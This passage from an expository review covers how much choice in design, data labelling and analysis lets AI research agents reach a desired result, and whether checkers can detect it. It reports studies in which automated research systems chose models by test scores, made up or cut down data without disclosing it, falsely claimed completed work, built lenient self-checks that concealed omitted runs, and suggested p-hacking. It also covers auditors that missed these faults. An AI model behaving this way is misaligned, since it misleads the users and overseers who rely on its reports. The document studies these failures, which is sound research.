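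### Listing the choices and checking them

Gao and Xiao use fewer agents. In their experiment on American market data, 150 agents had mostly rediscovered the same few choices. So for published papers they ask one agent to list the choices and give other agents the job of checking:

1. An agent reproduces the published estimates.
2. Another lists every plausible option, including ones it suspects are wrong. It found between 138 and 266 per paper.
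3. A separate agent rates each option valid, questionable or invalid. It selects the combinations to run and fixes the method for judging significance before any estimates exist.
4. Another agent writes and runs the code.
5. A reviewer checks the code, and nobody uses the results until the agents have resolved every serious error.

The code reviews found five errors bad enough to make results untrustworthy and 41 other major ones. In one case an agent had described an invalid procedure as a randomisation test, and the procedure would have produced plausible numbers.

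Across the ten papers, the rating agent judged 952 options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. The table gives the results for the specifications that counted. A specification supports the published conclusion if its estimate has the same direction as the published one and is significant at the 0.05 level. The last column shows the median estimate divided by the published one, using only specifications measured on a comparable scale.

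| Paper | Specifications | Same direction | Support conclusion | Median estimate relative to published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | 0.50 |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | 0.32 |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | 1.27 |
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% | 0.54 |
| D, second outcome | 96 | 40% | 7% | – |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | −0.27 |
| F, main analysis | 96 | 100% | 67% | – |
| F, secondary analysis | 74 | 68% | 20% | – |
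| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | 0.60 |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | 0.88 |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | 0.07 |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | 0.54 |

An assessment cost between $28 and $96, with a median of $56, and typically took about three hours of agent time. All ten papers came from one journal, and Gao and Xiao picked only five of them at random, so the table is not an estimate of how much published research is fragile.

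Most published effects kept their direction, but they often lost statistical significance. In paper C, the median estimate was larger than the published one, but only 3% of specifications supported the conclusion. This was because the treatment had applied to whole areas, while the authors had calculated standard errors as if it applied to smaller units. When the agents corrected this, the p-value for the paper's own specification rose from below 0.001 to 0.15.

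The share of supporting specifications can understate or overstate the support for a conclusion. If the p-value in every specification rose from 0.04 to 0.06, the share would fall from 100% to zero. Something close to this happened with Paper G, whose published analysis had p = 0.033. Each way of fixing a problem with its data raised the p-value to between 0.051 and 0.098. In Paper J, the share overstated the support. Nearly half of the specifications supported the conclusion, but 90 of those 91 failed a basic check because they also found an "effect" before the treatment had happened.

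### Who decides what is defensible?

Steegen and colleagues admit that a multiverse analysis is inherently subjective, because someone has to judge which options are reasonable. That judgement is still subjective when an AI model makes it. When Gao and Xiao had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeat all ten assessments, it gave the same validity rating to only 66% of the 334 options they could match. They counted six of the ten overall verdicts as agreeing.

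In three of the other four papers, the models chose different methods for judging significance. For paper H, the original assessment used randomisation inference, a kind of permutation test, and found no support. GPT-5.6 Sol used a method based on resampling groups and found 38% support. For the first outcome in paper D, support fell from 78% in the original assessment to zero in GPT-5.6 Sol's, because GPT-5.6 Sol judged that there were too few treated and untreated units for an informative p-value. The fourth disagreement, over paper I, occurred because GPT-5.6 Sol never listed a control for existing trends. It found 46% support, compared with 10% in the original.

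Human experts don't provide a firm standard either. Miao and colleagues asked people with doctoral-level statistical training to judge 40 of the agents' chosen analyses, with three reviewers for each. Agreement between pairs of reviewers was only 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. The AI reviewer matched the majority's judgement on 28 of the 40. The majority passed 31, so a reviewer who approved everything would have matched it on 31.

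Some doubtful analyses probably passed review. One human specification had a z-score of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03, meaning that about 66 of the agents' reviewed specifications had z-scores of −12.2 or lower. The data cover only about 107 combinations of country and year, so z-scores this low suggest that some specifications still treated thousands of respondents as independent evidence.

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, ask what makes options arbitrary in the first place. A multiverse analysis assumes that nobody has a good reason to prefer one option to another. If there is a reason, then treating the options as equals can bury a good analysis among poor ones. They distinguish three ways in which options can fail to be equivalent, and the school's data can illustrate all of them:

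- The options may measure the outcome with different quality, as a careful test and a hasty one would.
- They may estimate different effects, as keeping and dropping the injured pupil do.
- They may differ in precision, as final scores and changes in score do.

One of two specifications is significant if the school limits its multiverse to changes in score, and one of four if it also includes final scores. The finding about the course looks more fragile in the larger multiverse, but only because half of the specifications use a noisier comparison. Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend treating the analysis as exploratory when researchers do not know whether options are equivalent.

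Gao and Xiao's rating step removes many poor specifications, and their support figures exclude options that estimate a different quantity. Miao and colleagues' main collection is looser because it combines six survey questions and several measures of immigration. Its wide range of z-scores therefore reflects both how vague the question is and disagreement about how to answer it.

An analyst who writes the list can also bias it by adding weak alternatives or leaving out inconvenient ones. In *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact*, Heyman, Pronizius and colleagues (2025) suggest gathering the options from many researchers instead, and they tried this on a large international study of how people process words. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists from several AI models, which would have caught the missing trend control in paper I.

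### Should near-duplicates count equally?

Two specifications may differ only in whether they exclude people over 90 or over 91, and counting them separately gives that analysis double weight. Such near-duplicates can change the m-value without adding a new idea about how to analyse the data. In the example with 20 z-scores, a reported result of 2.3 has an m-value of 0.2. If an agent adds 20 slight variants of the specification that gave 0.9, the m-value drops to 0.1. If it instead adds 20 slight variants of the one that gave 2.6, the m-value rises to 0.95.

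Real collections of specifications contain many repeats, as Alizadeh and colleagues found with Claude Code. In paper A, the 216 specifications produced 191 distinct estimates. Gao and Xiao merge options that amount to the same calculation, but they still count each remaining specification once, even if it closely resembles the others.

Repeats also make a collection look more informative than it is. If all 4,392 specifications were independent, an m-value of 0.05 would have a standard error of about 0.005. If all the specifications from each agent were identical, only 60 would be independent, and the standard error would be about 0.04. The true standard error is somewhere between these two values. Miao and colleagues account for this by resampling whole agents when they calculate the margin of error, but that does not change how much weight each type of analysis gets.

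The same problem affects Miao and colleagues' most striking evidence that choices determine results. They trained a statistical model to predict the sign of an estimate using only the specification's choices, sample size and number of countries. Given one specification with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, the model ranked the positive one higher 92% of the time. In the immigration study with human researchers, by contrast, recorded choices explained almost none of the variation in estimates. But Miao and colleagues tested their model by holding back random specifications rather than whole agents, so it may often have trained on specifications very similar to the ones it had to predict.

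No way of weighting the possible analyses is neutral. Agentic Bootstrap gives more weight to choices that AI agents make often, so a common mistake looks typical and a rare improvement looks extreme. A grid like Gao and Xiao's gives every combination the same weight, so an analyst can change the result by splitting one option into three. Reporting the m-value or the share of support under several weightings would at least show how much the result depends on the weighting.

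### What do fixed lists miss?

Miao and colleagues told their agents to vary seven kinds of choice. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* let its agents work freely and sorted their decisions into 21 categories afterwards, but a third of the 1,120 decisions fit none of the categories.

*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) builds the list from the analyses themselves, using 204 of that study's AI analyses of the red-card data and the code of 19 human teams. A language model picks out each decision in the code and links it to any sentence in the report that describes it. It then merges decisions that do the same thing under different names. Finally, it treats two decisions as rival options at the same decision point if one competent analyst could not make both in the same script.

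The 223 analyses contained 3,946 individual decisions, which the method reduced to 777 options at 317 decision points. Most decision points were rare, and only 17 were both common (reached by at least a quarter of the analyses) and seriously contested. Even so, 60% of the most frequently used decision points had no counterpart in the list of 11 that *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* drew up for the same data. Some of the missing points appeared in over half of the analyses.

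The decision points predicted an AI analyst's verdict much better than they predicted its estimate. In analyses held back for testing, 36 decision points explained 29% of the variation in whether the analyst declared the hypothesis supported, but only 8% of the variation in the odds ratio (on a logarithmic scale). The choice of standard errors contributed most to predicting the verdict. That fits the DACA study and Gao and Xiao's assessments, in which choices about uncertainty often determined whether a result was significant without changing the estimate much. The decision-point results are associations, though, because nobody assigned the choices at random.

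From the written reports alone, Balaji and colleagues could recover about 64% of the decisions in the AI analysts' code and 53% of those in the human teams' code. Anyone who builds a multiverse from a published methods section therefore starts without many of the decisions the analysts made.

The project's list of decision points is not definitive. Repeated runs on identical input produced between roughly 281 and 317 decision points, though all 40 that more than ten analyses had reached were the same in two complete builds. Human raters also found that some decision points combined two separate choices, such as which variables to include and how to transform them. The project cost $804 for one question, not counting the cost of the analyses, and has covered only one dataset.

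A list built this way also can't include a method that none of the analysts used. Gao and Xiao's market agents, for example, never averaged relative changes, though most of the human finance teams did. If those agents had supplied the reference collection, many ordinary human analyses could have received very low m-values only because no agent had used the same methods.

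## How much more freedom comes from designing the study or producing the data?

The methods for measuring room for choice all start from a finished dataset. Every analyst of the school's course has the same twenty pupils and the same test scores. But someone chose the test, and a test with questions copied from the course would probably show a bigger gain than a general one. Neither an m-value nor a specification curve can reveal that choice, because every specification uses scores from the same test. An answerer that runs its own experiment or produces its own measurements makes many choices of this kind.

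### Thirteen designs for one hypothesis

*Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests* (Landy, Jia and colleagues, 2020) applied the many-analysts approach to experimental design. Fifteen teams designed short online studies of five hypotheses, with 12 or 13 designs for each. The original researchers supplied one design per hypothesis. The other designers received only a neutral version of the question, without the earlier, unpublished result. The organisers assigned participants to designs at random, so that differences in the results could not be explained by who took part. They ran the project twice, with about 7,500 people each time.

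| Hypothesis | Average effect (first, second sample) | Standard deviation of true effects across designs |
|---|---|---|
| People report being aware of their own automatic prejudices | 0.07, −0.07 | 0.53, 0.48 |
| Extreme first offers in a negotiation reduce trust | 1.04, 0.60 | 0.78, 0.51 |
| People morally praise those who keep working without needing the money | 0.33, 0.24 | 0.30, 0.22 |
| Opposition to doping depends more on a league's rules than on the law | 0.07, 0.03 | 0.20, 0.14 |
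| People who judge by moral rules rather than consequences are happier | 0.06, 0.03 (correlations) | about 0.1 (correlations) |

The first four rows use Cohen's d. Each design had roughly 550 to 600 participants, so sampling error alone would give a two-group estimate a standard deviation of only about 0.09. For four of the five hypotheses, different designs gave statistically significant effects in opposite directions. The same happened for three of the five in the second sample. Even the narrowest range, for doping in the second sample, ran from −0.37 to 0.26.

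Some of this variation comes from vague questions, as it did in the red-card study. "Trust" and "moral judgement" can mean several things, so two designs may measure different quantities. Some also comes from weak designs, since designs that outside researchers rated more highly tended to give larger effects in the predicted direction (a correlation of 0.31). But the overall results were much the same when Landy and colleagues dropped the 18 designs that scored below 5 out of 10. A team whose design gave a large effect for one hypothesis was also no more likely to get one for another.

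Repeating an experiment with the same design does little to reveal how much the result depends on that design. When Landy and colleagues combined their two samples, all five original designs reproduced the original findings, yet three of the five hypotheses had no convincing support across the full set of designs. In the original questionnaire on prejudice, for example, researchers asked people whether they "sometimes" had prejudiced feelings that they did not necessarily agree with. Most people agreed, and so did most new participants. Other teams' questions did not confirm the hypothesis, and Landy and colleagues suspect that the qualifiers had made agreement easy. Across all 64 designs, the effects in the two samples had a correlation of 0.92, so most designs produced similar effects in both samples.

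A designer may also be able to guess which design will give the desired answer, which would leave no discarded experiments for a reviewer to find. Landy and colleagues showed the materials to 141 researchers, whose average forecasts correlated at 0.71 with the observed effects. The forecasters could also tell, though much less well, which designs for the same hypothesis would give larger effects. But they badly underestimated how much design matters. Their average forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with 0.56 for the observed effects.

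### Does design matter more than analysis?

*Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* found about as much variation from design as from analysis. But 10 of its 11 design figures come from Landy and colleagues' five hypotheses, while its analysis figures come from other studies, which used observational data. Comparing design and analysis within the same experiments would be fairer.

In *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), 45 teams each designed an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. About half measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured donations to charity or generosity towards other participants. The organisers randomly assigned 18,123 people to the designs. The standard deviation of the true effects across designs was 0.185 when the organisers used each team's own preregistered analysis, and 0.169 when they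 used one standard analysis for every design.

If design and analysis contribute independently, their variances add, so the teams' choice of analysis contributed 0.185² − 0.169² = 0.0057, or about 17% of the total variance, and design contributed the rest. The confidence intervals for the two standard deviations overlap almost completely, so the true share could be quite different. Design probably offers more freedom than analysis in simple experiments like these, but this may not be true for observational data.

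The average effect was small and negative (d = −0.086). Under the standard analysis, seven of the 45 designs gave a significant negative effect (p < 0.05) and two gave a significant positive one. Someone who ran ten of these designs, picked at random, would have had an 85% chance of finding at least one significant negative effect and a 40% chance of finding at least one significant positive one. The teams' ratings of one another's designs did not predict effect size. Evidence that results varied between designs was weaker among the better-rated half, but variation is also harder to detect with half as many designs.

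Searching through designs is also more likely to produce a desired result than searching through analyses, because each experiment brings new participants. In the earlier model, trying ten specifications correlated at 0.8 gave a false positive 8.6% of the time. Chance errors in ten separate experiments are independent, so if no design has any effect, the rate is 22.4%. Suppose instead that the average effect is zero but true effects vary between designs as much as Huber and colleagues found, with a standard deviation 1.57 times the standard error. If those effects are normally distributed, the chance of at least one significant result in the desired direction rises to about 79%. Many of these results would replicate, because they are real effects of one particular design, and they are misleading only as answers to the general question.

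Running ten of Huber and colleagues' experiments would take about 4,000 participants, which limits how many designs a person can try. That limit mostly disappears when language models produce the data.

### Labels from a language model

Social scientists often need to label thousands of texts before they can analyse them, and many now use a language model to do it. This requires choosing a model, a prompt and settings such as the temperature. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested whether those choices change the conclusions. They generated 13 million labels by repeating 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, keeping the temperature at zero.

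They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt, and counted an error whenever the conclusions differed.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B (a very small model) | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
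| False positives, where human labels show no significant difference | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Missed effects, where human labels show one | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Reversed effects, where human labels show one | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall error rate | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels. Random labels rarely create a false positive, but they hide nearly every real effect. The models' labels created false positives about three times as often as random labels did, which suggests that the models' mistakes were not spread evenly between the groups.

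Even a small error rate can produce a false finding if the errors fall unevenly across the groups being compared. Suppose two parties' manifestos have 1,000 sentences each, half left-wing and half right-wing. A model labels one party's sentences perfectly but mislabels a tenth of the other party's left-wing sentences as right-wing, perhaps because of that party's style. The labels then put the right-wing share at 50% for one party and 55% for the other, a significant difference (p = 0.025), even though 97.5% of them are correct. Baumann and colleagues found real cases of this kind. On one task, labels with an accuracy score of 96% still led to the wrong conclusion 16% of the time.

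These error rates describe a researcher who picks a model and prompt without looking at the results. A researcher who wants a particular result can do much better:

- For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one.
- For 98.1% of those with a difference, at least one combination hid it.
- For 68.3% of those with a difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference in the opposite direction.

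Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered the first two figures to about 70% and 68%. For nearly every hypothesis, at least one combination also gave the correct conclusion.

The freedom in designing the study or producing the data comes on top of the freedom in the analysis. If an answerer publishes only its finished labels and code, a hundred independent teams could analyse the labels and all find the same false effect. They would have to label the texts again to discover the problem.

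#### What reduced the errors

More capable models made fewer errors, but with diminishing gains. Within the Llama family, the overall error rate fell from 50% at 1 billion parameters to 37% at 8 billion and 32% at 70 billion. Prompt style mattered little on average. Adding examples or more detail accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors that Baumann and colleagues could explain, though all the factors they recorded explained only 15% of the total.

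Human labels helped more. With 100 randomly chosen texts labelled by people and no model labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%. Mixing human labels with uncorrected model labels left it at 30% to 38%. A sample of 100 texts will miss many real effects, but with 1,000 human labels the overall error rate fell to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model.

One statistical correction uses human labels to estimate and remove the model's bias. It brought the false positive rate down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But such corrections raised the rate of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels.

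Baumann and colleagues calculate error rates by treating the conclusion from human labels as correct, although it is also an estimate. If human labels give p = 0.06 and a model's labels give 0.04, the model's result counts as a false positive. Such borderline cases produced the most errors, with false-positive rates close to 70%, but errors also occurred far from the threshold. The models they tested are also old, with GPT-4o among the strongest, and current models may make fewer mistakes.

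### AI agents as the subjects

Language models can also replace the participants in an experiment. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that researchers can then run another version of the experiment in seconds for pennies, and are free to change the model, the prompt, the rules for retrying and how they interpret replies.

Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to give estimates close to a number one has just seen. The versions differed in model family, system prompt, questions, the distance and presentation of the anchor, and the treatment of outliers. Results ranged from strong anchoring to the opposite effect, in which estimates moved away from the number.

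Part of that range may reflect real differences between models, so there may be no single answer for all of them. But a researcher could still pick three models because they agree and report that anchoring appears "across three models from different families". Readers would mistake this for a robustness check.

### What automated research systems pick

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that make many of these choices without a person. Both use language models to plan machine-learning experiments, run them and write a paper. Luo and colleagues gave them an invented task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have seen the answers in training.

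In one experiment on design, the systems had to choose four of 20 datasets on which to test a method. When The AI Scientist v2 was given the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for easier datasets, 47% of its choices came from the easiest fifth. Without those scores, 18% did, about the share expected by chance. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four datasets on the list, whatever their difficulty.

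The systems sometimes changed the data as well. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues randomly mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so no method should have scored much above 80% or 70%, respectively. In five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and in four of those runs the reported scores were between 97% and 100%. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed the change in neither paper. The AI Scientist v2 also failed to disclose it in some of its papers.

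#### Swapping the test scores

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the systems use test results to choose which experiment to take forward. Machine-learning researchers normally split their data into three parts. They fit a model on the training set, compare alternatives on the validation set, and use the test set once, at the end, to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new data. If they choose the model by its test score, the score partly reflects luck and is no longer a fair estimate.

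Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects per system. The five ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. In a second version, they reversed only the test scores, so that the best candidate on training and validation had the worst test score. Each system's selection step chose among the five candidates ten times per project in each version, making 200 choices per version. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same way in both versions.

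| Candidate's rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory: original | Agent Laboratory: reversed | AI Scientist v2: original | AI Scientist v2: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems responded to the test scores. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the lowest-ranked candidate in the original version, but picked it about half the time once that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory was less affected and still chose the top-ranked candidate more often than any other.

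The experiment shows which candidate the systems pick, but not how much this inflates the scores they report. A rough calculation suggests the inflation depends mainly on the size of the test set. Suppose five methods each have a true accuracy of 70% and their errors are independent. The best of the five test scores will average about 70.5% on 10,000 test examples, but about 72.4% on 500. With 100 methods, those averages rise to about 71.2% and 75.1%. Methods tested on the same examples tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the real inflation would usually be smaller.

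Later systems may behave differently. The bias arose because the step that chose between candidates had access to test scores in both systems, and a developer can withhold those scores until the choice is final. Luo and colleagues tested only two systems from a fast-moving field, and ran one with a substitute for its usual coding model. A reader of the finished paper would not see the rejected candidates, but a checker can use the systems' logs to help find them.

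### How the stages combine

None of these experiments measured how much freedom an AI system gains when it designs a study, produces the data and chooses the analysis. Landy and colleagues varied only the design, and Baumann and colleagues varied only the labelling. Luo and colleagues tested systems that controlled every stage, but examined one kind of choice at a time. Vaccaro's 2,430 versions included choices from all three stages, but they came from a fixed grid, not from a system trying to support an answer.

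Adding up the separate results would be a guess. If the three stages are independent and each adds variation with a standard deviation of s, the estimates of honest researchers, who choose without regard to the result, will have a standard deviation of √3 × s, or about 1.7s, because some of their choices cancel out. A researcher who shifts the estimate by s in the same direction at every stage moves it by 3s. The spread among honest researchers would therefore understate how far a biased one could move the estimate, and the gap would grow with the number of stages the biased researcher controls.

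But the stages may not be independent. A randomised experiment leaves less room for choice in the analysis, so an AI system that must run one could gain freedom in designing the study and lose some in analysing the results. To measure the total freedom, researchers could give the same AI system the same question and the same preferred answer three times: first with finished data, then with raw texts to label, and finally with only a budget for running its own experiment.

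## Can a checker tell that an analysis was picked for its result?

A checker can look for errors or for selection. An error, such as counting each pupil twice, makes an analysis wrong whatever its result. Selection means choosing an analysis because of its result, and a selected analysis may contain no errors. Most of the checks that researchers have tried on AI analysts look mainly for errors.

### Rerunning the code

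A rerun confirms only that the code produces the reported number, so it cannot reveal whether the analysis was picked for its result. It also misses many mistakes, because wrong code often runs without an error message. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 runs in which DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent, scored zero on tasks from a set of 1,054. In 405 of those runs (70%), the agent gave a normal-looking but wrong answer, even though it checks its own work as it goes. RADAR, a system that validates an agent's steps while the agent works, reduced these silent errors to 289 on the same set of tasks.

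Researchers could count the mistakes in those tasks because the tasks have known answers. Nobody already knows whether the school's course works, and dropping the injured pupil breaks no rule that a program could enforce.

### Reading the report

Miao and colleagues asked reviewers to judge the 160 analyses that their agents with opposing beliefs put forward. Each reviewer received the research question, a description of the data and a summary of one analysis, which covered the outcome, sample, control variables, model and standard errors. The reviewer decided whether a competent researcher could defend the analysis as one reasonable way to answer the question.

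The AI reviewer, which ran on a different company's model from the analysts, passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%). Another agent had already corrected the standard errors where necessary, so the pass rate would probably have been lower without that help. Human experts also judged 40 of the analyses, with three experts for each, without knowing that AI agents had produced them or what the agents believed. At least two of the three experts passed the analysis in 31 cases (78%).

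The 78% is weaker evidence of quality than it seems. Individual reviewers passed 69% of the analyses on average. At that rate, their agreement score of 0.30 means two reviewers agreed about 60% of the time. If they had passed 69% of the analyses at random, two reviewers would have agreed 57% of the time, and a majority of three would have passed 77%. The votes therefore do little to identify the sound analyses, and they only weakly support Miao and colleagues' conclusion that the opposing results came from sound methods.

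Even a perfect reviewer could not have found selection in this test. Under the instructions, a different defensible measure, sample or model did not count as a mistake. Reviewers did not see the other 99 specifications each agent had fitted. The published example summaries also contain no estimates, so a reviewer could not have connected a choice with its result.

The AI reviewer's pass rates did not differ significantly between the opposing sides on any of the four questions. But with 20 analyses per side, only a large gap, such as 20 passes against 15, would have been significant. Agents on both sides also had a belief that could influence their choices, so similar pass rates cannot show whether steered analyses pass as often as unsteered ones.

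### Reading the log

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* allows that comparison because some of its analysts worked under neutral instructions. Its AI auditor read the full transcripts and scored 13 aspects of each analysis, such as whether it estimated the right quantity and whether the evidence justified the conclusion. The auditor then gave each analysis an overall verdict and excluded about a third of the runs.

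| Instructions to the analyst | All runs excluded | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3 235B | Qwen3 Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis is probably false | 21% | 8% | 21% | 13% | 31% |
| Neutral | 23% | 5% | 29% | 19% | 29% |
| Hypothesis is almost certainly true | 22% | 3% | 21% | 17% | 31% |
| Find support | 53% | 41% | 39% | 33% | 82% |
| Find support (more forceful) | 57% | 48% | 32% | 57% | 84% |

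Analysts given only a stated belief failed the audit about as often as neutral ones. Asking analysts for support more than doubled the exclusion rate, and the auditor's comments on those runs mentioned specification search and exaggerated conclusions far more often, so the auditor was detecting some selection as well as errors. But it may have had an easier task than a real checker, because the transcripts may have included the request.

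An auditor that rejects 57% of forcefully steered runs offers little protection against someone who can try again. If each attempt independently has a 43% chance of passing, at least one of five attempts will pass 94% of the time. Many of the runs that pass will support the hypothesis, though not all, because the audit reduced the effect of the requests without removing it. A checker therefore needs the logs of every attempt, including those the analyst never submitted.

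Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help a checker detect faults when added to the finished paper. They tested four faults, each on 200 projects from their two automated research systems. Half of the projects had the fault, which the researchers planted by hand where it was rare. The checker was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Fault | Detected from paper alone | Detected with logs and code | False alarms from paper alone | False alarms with logs and code |
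|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Leaking test data into training | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misusing metrics | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selecting results after seeing test scores | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |

The model's overall accuracy was 51% with the paper alone, about as good as guessing, and 74% with the logs and code. In both settings, it was worst at detecting results that a system had selected after seeing the test scores.

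Even with the logs, a detector with these rates would wrongly flag many papers. If one paper in ten had selected results, it would flag 31% of papers, and only about a fifth of those would have the fault. Newer models may do better, but this one had the help of a prompt written for each fault.

Auditors can also overlook a missing disclosure. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which describes a research system with its own audit agents, tested auditors on another coding agent's work. The agent's report no longer included a warning that the same validation data had been used to both choose and evaluate the model. All three auditors missed the change. In another case, auditors found inflated scores 7 times out of 9.

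Checkers may also define selection too narrowly. *FARS* (2026) describes a system that generated 166 research papers. The review standard it sets out requires reviewers to compare each paper with its code, logs and raw output, and lists as a fault reporting a more favourable configuration than the one the paper describes. That definition doesn't cover a system that tries 20 configurations, picks the best and describes it accurately.

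### What auditors find in AI-written papers

Comparing papers with their records reveals many errors. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, mostly from American national laboratories, for unpublished ideas that would extend their own work. Nine AI agents each pursued 15 of these ideas and wrote a paper on each. An AI judge then compared the 135 papers with their code and logs. The judge's integrity test, described in *Beyond fabrication* (2026), covered, among other things, whether the reported values trace to recorded outputs and whether the described method matches the code. The judge failed 114 of the papers.

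| Problem | Papers affected (of 135) |
|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| False claims of completed work | 68 |
| Held-out data used in development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

Lee and colleagues call the 114 papers "not honest", but some mismatches between paper and code may be careless mistakes. The test was also strict, since a paper failed if it fell short on any item, but 104 papers would still have failed with a pass mark of 90% of the items.

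Six of the nine agents received no passes, while GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of 15 papers. The judge was also GPT-6 Astra, so it may have favoured its own model's work. The same doubt arises in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, where the auditor excluded its own model's runs least often.

Of the listed faults, using held-out data in development is the closest to picking an analysis for its result, because it lets an agent choose a method by its test results. It affected far fewer papers than the most common errors, but the records may have been too poor to reveal every case. The supporting files were inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions. The required files included a timestamped plan written before the evaluation runs and a record of attempted work. Without them, a checker cannot compare the experiments in the paper with those the agent planned or abandoned.

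Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found that the agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then built its completeness check from that program's list instead of the plan, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found similar problems when eight agents attempted 100 research tasks. It counted 625 cases of overclaiming, 498 of omitted limitations and 484 of gaps between the report and the log, but only 125 of invented results. A checker who looks only for invented numbers would miss most of these cases.

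More capable agents will probably make fewer of these errors. An analysis that an agent picked for its result would then be more likely to pass an integrity check, because it would have fewer unrelated mistakes for a checker to find.

### Working alongside the agent

A person who works with an agent throughout an analysis can question each choice as it comes up. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested how well this works in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference. Each used an AI agent to analyse data from an invented farming cooperative and recommend what to do with its advisory programme.

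The task included four analytic decisions, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes several of them. For example, participants could measure yield per hectare or relative to operating costs. They could also compare farms' adjusted levels or their changes over time, much as the school can adjust final scores for earlier ones or compare the changes in scores.

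A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation. Participants did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, the agent was Claude Code with Opus 4.8. A hidden prompt set its preferences but required it to stay honest and to switch if the data clearly supported the other option.

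Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytic decisions, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. If the decisions were independent, participants would choose the agent's option in all four about 55% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

The agent's preferred recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the agent may still have shaped the outcome by influencing the analysis. Among participants who recommended either expanding or ending the programme, the agent's four analytic preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdagdelen and colleagues describe that comparison as exploratory.

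By following the agent, the participants stopped being an independent check on its choices. Following it was not an error, because both options were defensible and the agent may have made a good case. When the participants justified their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A manager who read their explanations would probably think that an expert had made the choices independently.

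The trial covered only one invented task, which took about an hour, and experts may defer less when they know the data well or have more at stake. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. The effect on the analytic decisions is so large that it is unlikely to depend on that timing.

The person using the AI may also want a particular result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps people run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. Some users asked it whether the result was significant in any seven-day period. In some sessions, the agent itself suggested p-hacking, such as removing days with unfavourable readings. A checker would see this in the conversation log but might not see it in a report of the chosen seven days.

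### Five ways to get the same p-value

An answerer could report that the school's course raised scores by 4 points, with p = 0.014, for any of these reasons:

| How the answerer got the result | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| It invented the number | Rerunning the code |
| It made a coding mistake | Comparing the code with the data and the described method |
| It ran four specifications and reported the only significant one | A complete log |
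| It looked at the scores, then chose and ran one test | A log shows the order of events, but not which test it would have run on other scores |
| It guessed which specification would be significant and ran only that one | Possibly nothing in the log |

In the last three cases, the analysis may contain no error. An m-value can show that the result is unusual, but not why the answerer chose it.

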